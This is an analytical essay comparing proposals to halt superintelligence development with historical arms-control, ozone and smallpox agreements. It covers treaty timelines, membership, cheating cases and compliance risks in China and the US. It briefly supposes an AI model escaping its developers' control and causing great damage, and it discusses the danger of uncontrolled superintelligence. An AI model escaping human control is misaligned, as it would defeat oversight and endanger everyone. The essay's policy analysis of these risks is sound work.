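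A cartel might reduce the fear of disguised weapons, but it would not solve the problem that Plan A and MIRI's draft address, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous in a civilian laboratory too. The "dead zone" argument also applies less to counting chips than to examining what they do, since even Friedman accepts that governments can observe large data centres and chip factories more easily than ordinary software. The argument is strongest against the parts of the plans in which foreign inspectors read code or examine training data.

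Nuclear technology may not have been as easy to classify as Vaynman and Volpe suggest. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most nuclear proliferation crises involved disagreements about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began. Governments established those boundaries through long negotiations. They might be able to do the same for AI, but the nuclear example gives little reason to expect a quick result.

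### What shocks have changed

The opposite objection starts from the fact that unprecedented agreements do happen. For much of the Cold War, the United States demanded inspections on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union refused. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspections, and the United States then backed away from its own demand, as Chayes and Chayes point out.

Karl Mueller observes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that many people who predict extraordinarily rapid progress in AI also assume that the hostility between the United States and China will stay as it is. Downs and colleagues, despite their emphasis on punishment, concede that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement. A plan that looks impossible now could therefore become possible if conditions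 changed.

Supporters of this view often mention the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. By the following summer they had agreed to set up a hotline and had joined Britain in signing a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

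The crisis almost certainly helped, but it did not make the governments give up much. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. After the crisis they still could not agree on inspections, because Moscow offered two or three a year and Washington wanted at least seven. They avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and both countries went on testing underground. The hotline did not limit any weapons. The Soviet Union continued a huge expansion of its missile forces, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

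The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had a similar effect. Within five months governments had negotiated conventions on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and helping affected countries. They did not adopt a broader convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it left each country responsible for regulating its own plants.

Other shocks produced no agreement or made the competition worse. Röhrlich considers it "too simple" to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the people involved thought they could not prevent the spread, and it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within months by ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

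Leaders probably reacted differently in 1949 and 1962 because they had different ideas of what had gone wrong. In 1949 the American government feared losing its advantage and tried to restore it. During the missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments both feared a war that neither could control. A shock from AI could have either effect. If a model escaped its developers' control and caused great damage, American and Chinese leaders might both conclude that they had to slow down. A sudden American breakthrough would instead give China a strong reason to speed up.

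Preparation seems to matter as well. The negotiators of 1963 could act quickly because they had spent years discussing a test ban and could choose a version that needed no inspectors. MIRI and the AI Futures Project can reasonably argue that governments should develop treaty texts and monitoring equipment before a crisis. But the cases give little reason to expect that a crisis alone would lead governments to accept limits as strict as those the two groups propose.

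### Choosing cases fairly

People on either side can support their argument by choosing cases that suit it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, finds that the debate about nuclear analogies is sometimes "overly selective", and points to agreements that failed or stalled as well as those that lasted. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, while Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a relative success, came into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons.

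Leaving out failed negotiations can make the odds look much better than they are. Suppose governments try to negotiate 20 demanding agreements, sign five and keep four. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties finds a success rate of 80%. A government about to start negotiations would want to know that only 20% of attempts succeeded.

The bias does little harm when MIRI cites START I only to show that rivals can accept certain inspections. But that one example is not enough to estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree, or how long they would comply.

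A fair comparison would choose cases by the situation governments faced, before looking at the outcomes. It would cover attempts by rivals to restrict something valuable to them, including talks that collapsed, such as those on the Baruch Plan, and treaties that never entered into force, such as SALT II. It would also include agreements that governments later abandoned or secretly violated, and shocks that led to no agreement. Restrictions that nobody proposed because they seemed hopeless would be the hardest cases to find, and leaving them out would still make success look somewhat too common. The list would be short and varied, so it could support rough judgements better than precise percentages.

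A list of treaties would also miss some successes. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later. The two leaders moved thousands of warheads towards storage or destruction without a treaty or inspections, and American officials could never be sure how fully Russia kept Gorbachev's promise.

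## How long agreements took to negotiate and take effect

Gorbachev answered Bush's offer of September 1991 in eight days, because the two leaders did not have to agree on a text or wait for a legislature's approval. By contrast, the seven treaties listed here took between two and seventeen years from the start of formal talks to the day they became binding. The two slowest, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, are among those that MIRI's draft agreement copies most.

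| Agreement | First serious proposal | Formal talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | Required cuts complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 (India) | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | None required |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | October 1958 (Ireland) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | No dated cuts |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 (NATO) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | May 1991 |
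| START I | May 1982 (United States) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | December 2001 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1969 (Soviet bloc) | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | July 2023 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | May 1981 (UN Environment Programme) | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | None required |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | April 1983 (Nordic countries) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | January 1996 in richer countries, January 2010 in the rest |

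Some of these dates are debatable. The group that began work on chemical weapons in 1980 had no authority to negotiate a full treaty until 1984, and counting from then would shorten the negotiating time by four years. For the Montreal Protocol, the last column refers to the end of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, apart from a few exempted uses, rather than the halving agreed in 1987.

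All seven treaties in the table took effect, so it leaves out the worst cases. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not.

The next table gives the intervals, with the quickest treaty first. The last column shows when each treaty would have entered into force if formal talks had begun in December 2026 and gone at the same pace.

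| Agreement | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to completed cuts | In force, if talks had begun in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 9m | 1y 3m | 7y (richer countries) | January 2029 |
| NPT | 2y 10m | 1y 8m | – | June 2031 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 4y 9m | 2m | – | November 2031 |
| INF Treaty | 6y | 5m | 2y 11m | June 2033 |
| Vienna Convention | 3y 2m | 3y 6m | – | August 2033 |
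| START I | 9y 1m | 3y 4m | 7y | May 2039 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12y 9m | 4y 3m | 26y 2m | January 2044 |

### Why some treaties moved quickly

After nearly five years of talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the nuclear test ban treaty in ten days in Moscow in July 1963. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. Only those three governments had to ratify it. None of its five articles required anyone to dismantle a weapon or admit an inspector.

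The three governments had also stopped testing before they had a treaty, within days of the start of talks in 1958 and without signing anything. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. This is probably the best precedent for the training pause that opens Plan A, and it suggests that a pause need not wait for ratification. However, governments could detect large nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, and a training run gives off no such signal.

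Having few parties also helped the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified it in under six months and then destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in three years, so a treaty can make deep cuts and still take effect quickly. Negotiating the treaty took longer. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 and returned in March 1985, and the main obstacle remained until early 1987, when Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences.

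The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated START I, but the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in May 1992 to join the treaty and give up the weapons on their territory, but Russia would not let START I take effect until all three had also joined the NPT. Ukraine was the last to do so, in December 1994. The negotiators could not have planned for this delay, and an AI agreement that took several years to take effect would be exposed to similar surprises, including ordinary changes of government.

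About 40 countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and any of them could block the text. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary did so in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The US Senate had put off its vote that autumn and now had a deadline, because countries that ratified late would have no say in setting up the new inspectorate. It approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The deadline seems to have hurried the Senate, although the treaty would have taken effect without the United States if the vote had failed.

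The Montreal Protocol is the fastest case in the table. Its formal negotiation took nine months in 1986 and 1987, but governments had been discussing the issue for more than five years. Dozens of countries took part in the talks, though few affected the outcome, because the main bargain was between the European Community and a group of countries led by the United States. These governments had already argued about controls on CFCs for several years while drafting the Vienna Convention. They failed to agree on any controls in 1985, but they signed the convention anyway and asked for talks on a separate protocol.

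The protocol also gave its parties a quick way to tighten it. They can shorten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party, including those who voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both methods at a meeting in London in June 1990. The stricter schedule for CFCs was binding by March 1991, about eight months later, while the amendment took effect in August 1992, after more than two years. In November 1992 governments used the faster method again to move the end of CFCs in richer countries from 2000 to 1996.

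An AI agreement would need a similar way to tighten its limits, because better algorithms would keep weakening its compute thresholds. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold that took eight months to lower would allow training about twice as effective by the time the change took effect as on the day governments agreed to it. If the change took as long as the London amendment, the training would be about ten times as effective. The emergency power to tighten thresholds in MIRI's draft would be much faster than the ozone rules if the United States and China agreed. The ozone rules would work better if either country disagreed, because they give no single country a veto.

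### The plans' deadlines

None of the seven treaties went from opening talks to entry into force within the year or so that Plan A allows. Only the Montreal Protocol was signed in that time.

The comparison is more favorable to Plan A if the time is counted from a shock instead of from the first formal meeting, since the plan also begins with an alarmed government. The test ban took effect twelve months after the Cuban missile crisis. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report, and it took effect after 43 months. Plan A's one year matches the test ban, the faster of the two, but Plan A depends on inspectors, which the test ban did not need.

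Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, Plan A's equivalent of the earlier talks on ozone and nuclear testing would have to take place in 2027 and 2028. This supports Kokotajlo's second thoughts about a timeline in which nothing important happens before the deal.

The 120-day deadline for chips in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft should be compared with the later columns of the table. Governments have met similar deadlines for declaring what they own. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each new party 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. American and Soviet inspectors checked the initial declarations under the INF Treaty within 90 days of the treaty taking effect.

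Physical changes took much longer, from about three years for the INF missiles to 26 for chemical weapons. Those periods are a poor guide to AI because engineers had to build special plants to destroy nerve agents safely, whereas an operator can switch off a server in minutes. The 120 days look achievable if most large data centres can become declared facilities and only smaller clusters have to move, but much less so if governments have to build new sites first.

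*A Narrow Path* begins with national laws, which need no treaty but can also be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. That is longer than the Montreal Protocol took from the opening of talks to entry into force, although the AI Act does not ban large training runs or superintelligence.

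Mutual Assured AI Malfunction needs no treaty at first, so the time past treaties took is a poor guide to how quickly it could begin. Its supporters would add verification later, and that would face the same delays as any other negotiated agreement.

### Whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050

These speeds may be adequate or far too slow, depending on when very advanced AI arrives. In a story by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030. The group does not claim to know the year, but it considers such an early arrival likely enough to base a whole plan on it.

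*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

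If the deadline is the start of 2030, only talks as fast as the Montreal Protocol's would produce a binding agreement in time, even if they began in December 2026. With a 2047 deadline, all seven treaties would be in force in time, the Chemical Weapons Convention with three years to spare. Five of the seven would be in force by the end of August 2033, so moving a forecast from 2030 to 2034 means four more would meet the deadline. Moving it from 2034 to 2050 adds only two more.

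The later forecasts are less reassuring than their dates suggest. A median of 2050 means that AGI, if it comes this century, is as likely to come before that year as after it, and a forecaster with that median can still give the early 2030s a serious chance. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An agreement like MIRI's would have to take effect well before AGI, because it is meant to stop the training runs that might lead there.

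Under either forecast, however, a government could start by opening talks, which would not commit any country to sign. If there turned out to be more time, governments could use it to negotiate better inspections. Waiting for the forecasters to agree might leave too little time, even for an agreement that moved as quickly as the Montreal Protocol.

### Where diplomacy had got to by December 2026

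The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions. The American version calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean the two countries are discussing limits on superintelligence.

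The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the two sides expected to use these exchanges to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. More than six weeks after the announcement, he still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish. The Cold War hotline was working ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement to create it, so the incident channel is not yet slow by comparison.

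Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump said afterwards that they both considered some safety measures, at least minimal ones, a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted this agreement among the trip's main achievements.

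The agreement is hard to assess because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, no written statement from the meeting includes it and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account says only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries took two years to extend that principle from nuclear weapons to other major operations.

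All this fits the early stages of MIRI's gradual route and comes before the "formal talks begin" column in the table. Three governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958, but the American and Chinese governments have not announced any talks on limiting training runs or counting each other's chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. During his visit, Trump also declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A fourth meeting between the two presidents was due in Miami in mid-December.

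Trump's accord with American technology companies, signed at the White House on 29 September, moved much faster than any treaty because it is voluntary. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes it as a code of conduct on AI safety. The accord could apply at once, but a company can abandon it as quickly, and it doesn't bind China or any other government. It could still help later negotiations, because American officials would find it easier to offer to admit foreign auditors if companies were already used to outside auditors at home.

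On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a weaker request, for countries "to begin discussions". A year is realistic for discussions, and perhaps for shared principles that each country adapts to its own system, which Mediafax says the organisers had in mind. A binding treaty negotiated in a year would be close to the fastest on record. Guterres was about to leave office, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

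Two days earlier, governments meeting in Geneva had shown how slow UN talks can be. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, since 2014. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the meeting instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The forum has 128 members and works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block binding rules.

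The chemical weapons negotiators worked by consensus, as do the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and they took more than twelve years to reach a signed text. By 2028 the Geneva talks will have lasted longer than that. The plans for superintelligence would mostly avoid the Geneva forum's rules by starting with two countries, and the slow pace there is a strong reason to do so. But the two countries may also be reluctant to accept limits, since the United States was among those resisting binding limits on a much narrower military use of AI.

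Opinion among other governments may be shifting. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg that some developing countries had then suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. They saw the NPT in much the same way. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments should discuss safety and risk. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that on 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the European Union should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement on AI safety. This call resembles the proposals in the first column of the table, although India's in 1954 and Ireland's in 1958 were much more specific about what to stop.

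Even the Montreal Protocol took more than five years to get from its first proposal to entry into force, and the NPT took more than eleven. If formal talks on binding limits opened in November 2027, at the end of Guterres's year, an agreement that took as long from that stage as the Montreal Protocol did would take effect in December 2029. One that took as long as the NPT would take effect in May 2032.

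## How many states joined, and how many cheated

An agreement that takes effect in time can still fail if important countries stay out or members cheat. How much cheating it can survive depends on how violations cause harm.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, explains the difference in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of harmful chemicals countries release, so if governments make 99% of the cuts they promised, the world gets most of the benefit. Barrett calls this a summation problem. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the others.

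People who want to ban superintelligence describe a weakest-link problem. If one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, a ban that stopped every project but one would fail. Suppose each country able to build superintelligence has a 99% chance of complying in any year, independently of the others. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* covers, the chance that nobody cheats is 67% with two such countries and 13% with ten. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why the number of countries able to cheat matters. Any country with smallpox could have spoiled the eradication campaign, but most countries lack the chips and engineers to build superintelligence. A ban would lose this advantage if better algorithms made the work cheaper.

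Smallpox eradication and an AI ban also give the last holdout different incentives. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the remaining one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop paying for vaccination. Under an AI ban, a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have more to gain from cheating once its competitors had stopped.

### Who joined and who stayed out

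| Treaty | Parties | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 190, or 191 with North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
| Montreal Protocol | 198, including every UN member | None |

The nuclear figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The number of members varies by source because governments disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal, announced in 2003, was valid. About 98% of countries belong to the NPT. But a ban depends most on the countries that have nuclear weapons, and four of those nine (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the treaty.

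Membership also took decades to build. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 59 countries signed the NPT when it opened in 1968. The early absentees included France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk. France and China did not join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty could do some good without them because they already had nuclear weapons, but an agreement to halt superintelligence could not wait 22 years for China.

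The NPT still did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, and Asterisk's explanation is that most governments decided the bomb was not worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave it up, suppliers restricted exports, and countries that continued risked sanctions or attack. An AI agreement could copy the penalties more easily than the protection. A country is more willing to give up its own bomb when an ally with nuclear weapons promises to defend it, but under a ban on superintelligence no country would have one to defend its allies with.

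Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's full membership largely to its design. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, responsible for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. From 1990, richer countries also paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Cutting emissions was also unusually worthwhile, since the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving American emissions would bring the country benefits worth 65 times the cost, even if no other country acted.

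Trade penalties worked much less well for Atlantic tuna. The organisation that regulates the catch had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote, and countries that ignored its rules could sell their fish elsewhere. MIRI's agreement would deny advanced chips to outsiders. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips if the main suppliers had joined, but less on China as it learns to make its own.

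States can also leave a treaty. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that in September 2026 the lawmakers complained that international inspections had only helped Iran's enemies to find targets. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that by late November members of parliament had introduced withdrawal bills, and that the head of the national security committee promised to pass them quickly if Iran's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not yet done so. The lawmakers' complaint points to a problem for AI plans that combine inspections with a right to attack, because a government may refuse to reveal its data centres if it thinks it is supplying a list of targets.

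### What the cheats did

The IAEA's board has found six NPT members, about 3% of the total, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. But most members never tried to build a bomb, so the rate must be much higher among countries that were seriously tempted. The most important breaches of the nuclear, biological, chemical and ozone treaties stayed hidden for very different lengths of time.

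| Breach | Scale | Time to detection | Who found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Thousands of staff | About 10 years, to 1991 | UN inspectors after the Gulf War, helped by a defector | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea's plutonium | Possibly enough for one or two bombs | About 3 years, to 1992 | IAEA inspectors | Negotiated freeze in 1994 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | About 14 years, to 1989 | A defector | Russian admission in 1992, then visits that soon ended |
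| Syria's chemical attacks after joining | Repeated use of chlorine and sarin | Days for the attacks, months or years to establish blame | Witnesses, doctors and international investigators | American-led missile strikes; loss of voting rights in 2021 |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | About 7,000 extra tonnes a year | About 5 years, to 2018 | Atmospheric scientists | Chinese government crackdown |

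Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a nuclear site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked only the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared. After the war exposed the programme, the IAEA wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, but each country can choose whether to accept them. According to Asterisk, 140 have.

Detecting cheating early helps only if governments are willing and able to act on it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It told them it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once, but within months their samples showed that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. Other governments then had 14 years before its first nuclear test in 2006, but they did not prevent it.

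The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while helping to launch the treaty that banned them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The treaty had no inspectors to settle the matter. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on governments' reports about themselves. It also describes how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002.

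Syria's case shows how quickly a threat can bring a country into a treaty. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people on 21 August 2013, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan that the United States had agreed with Russia. By the following June, international teams had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from Syria while the country was still at war.

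The threat of force achieved a large and rapid disarmament, but Syria had not declared everything. Its forces were using chlorine as a weapon by April 2014, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. UN-backed investigators blamed the Syrian government six months later, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their work. After the government fell in December 2024, international inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to chemical weapons, compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

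CFC-11 is a banned chemical that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese officials raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to around their earlier level. Because ozone loss depends on the total emitted by all countries, a breach of this size was tolerable, and it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most.

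A five-year error could be disastrous for a superintelligence ban. Plan A's designers estimate that it would leave more than a decade to catch a covert project. Iraq hid its programme for about a decade, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for longer. Plan A would have far better monitoring than the treaties those two countries broke, but the time it allows for detection is not generous by historical standards. Of the five breaches, only North Korea's was discovered through a treaty's routine inspections.

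### How smallpox reached zero

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and the campaign against it is the clearest case of an effort that had to succeed in every country, and did. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal in 1959. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports that about 30 countries stopped the disease over the next seven years with little outside help. It survived in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1967, when smallpox still killed at least 1.5 million people, the WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate it within ten years.

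Biology explains much of the success in eradicating smallpox. The virus had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected people for years. An earlier campaign against yellow fever had failed because monkeys carried that disease. Politics also helped, and Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, emphasises the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Health workers first tried to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population, and then everyone, but found it more efficient to search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them.

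Even so, the campaign came close to failing. Some governments, including Brazil's, at first declined to start vaccination programmes. Cohen recounts that the head of the WHO wanted an American in charge so that the United States would be blamed when it failed. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett estimates that eradication was worth more than 400 times its cost, yet donors were slow to pay. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, puts donors' total contribution at $98 million, less than half of the $200 million that the affected countries spent.

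The last stage of smallpox eradication was slow. By the end of 1975 only Ethiopia had known cases, but the disease spread from there to Somalia, which recorded more than 3,000 cases in 1977. The last naturally infected person fell ill that October, almost two years after the campaign had cleared Asia. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. The WHO spent two years searching for hidden cases before it declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

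A ban on superintelligence would lack several of the advantages that smallpox eradication had. Smallpox caused a visible rash, whereas a hidden training run would have no such obvious sign. Countries could stop paying for vaccination once smallpox was gone, but a ban would have to continue while the benefits people gave up probably grew. Even smallpox was useful to the Soviet government, which produced the virus as a weapon despite having proposed the eradication campaign and donated vaccine to it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons programme, later claimed that it kept a stock of about 20 tonnes.

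### Compliance inside China

A treaty binds governments, but companies and officials have to carry it out. A red-team study looked for ways Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* could fail in China. Its author expects problems at four levels.

The first is the national regulator, which the plan needs to be independent, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, the authorities blocked the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. A regulator that acts against a company when leaders want it to may also relax when they change their minds. In the study's first scenario, officials start by tolerating small omissions in reports about training runs and end up overlooking a project close to superintelligence.

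Local officials are the next weak point, because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped when the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might similarly protect a successful AI company, for example by delaying inspections or helping it adjust its safety tests.

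Companies may also evade the rules on their own. The author cites Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rivals. An AI laboratory might train several models below the licensing threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and later combine them into a much more capable one. How well this would work is uncertain, but splitting a project to stay below a limit is a common way to avoid regulation.

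Finally, the Chinese government itself might defect. It will have less reason to comply once China can make its own chips and no longer needs foreign ones. That might already be true by Phase 1, when the plan addresses defection. The author compares such a defection to North Korea's departure from the NPT and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The proposed fixes try to use the Chinese system instead of changing it. Regulators could be competent and open to outside checks without being independent, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where two national bodies work alongside the IAEA. Foreign experts could offer local officials equipment and training, and so see more of what those officials were doing. Party committees inside companies could watch for violations. To discourage defection, the treaty would include the threat of sanctions from the start and offer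 members advanced chips, a role in the joint research project GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because China, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, admits IAEA inspectors voluntarily, and they visit only a few of its facilities. Giving the Party more control over laboratories would also help mainly with the first three problems. If the leadership itself decided to cheat, the same committees could help hide it.

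The CFC-11 case supports the view that Beijing's attitude matters most. Much of the illegal gas came from the same two provinces as the false pollution reports, and in both cases local evasion declined when the central government seriously tried to stop it. But all this evidence comes from other industries, none of which offered China anything as valuable as a lead in AI.

### Compliance inside the United States

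American regulators have more legal independence than Chinese ones, but that independence is limited. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of nuclear plants. Companies and citizens can challenge American regulators in court, which would help expose a regulator that ignored violations. But an AI company could also sue to delay an order to stop training.

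US state governments compete for AI investment much as Chinese provinces do, and more than 30 offer tax breaks for data centres. They would find it harder than the provinces to hide a forbidden project, because federal agencies can inspect companies directly and journalists can investigate, but they could still press Congress to weaken the rules.

American companies have also misled regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the agency about the flight-control software. Under the plan in *A Narrow Path*, AI companies could likewise mislead regulators who relied on them for technical knowledge.

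The US federal government might defect too, legally or otherwise. It left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues note that it also rejected a proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy its stockpile by 2007. The country obtained an extension to 2012 but missed that deadline too, finishing in 2023. Inspectors knew about the delay throughout, so it caused far less suspicion than a hidden stockpile would have.

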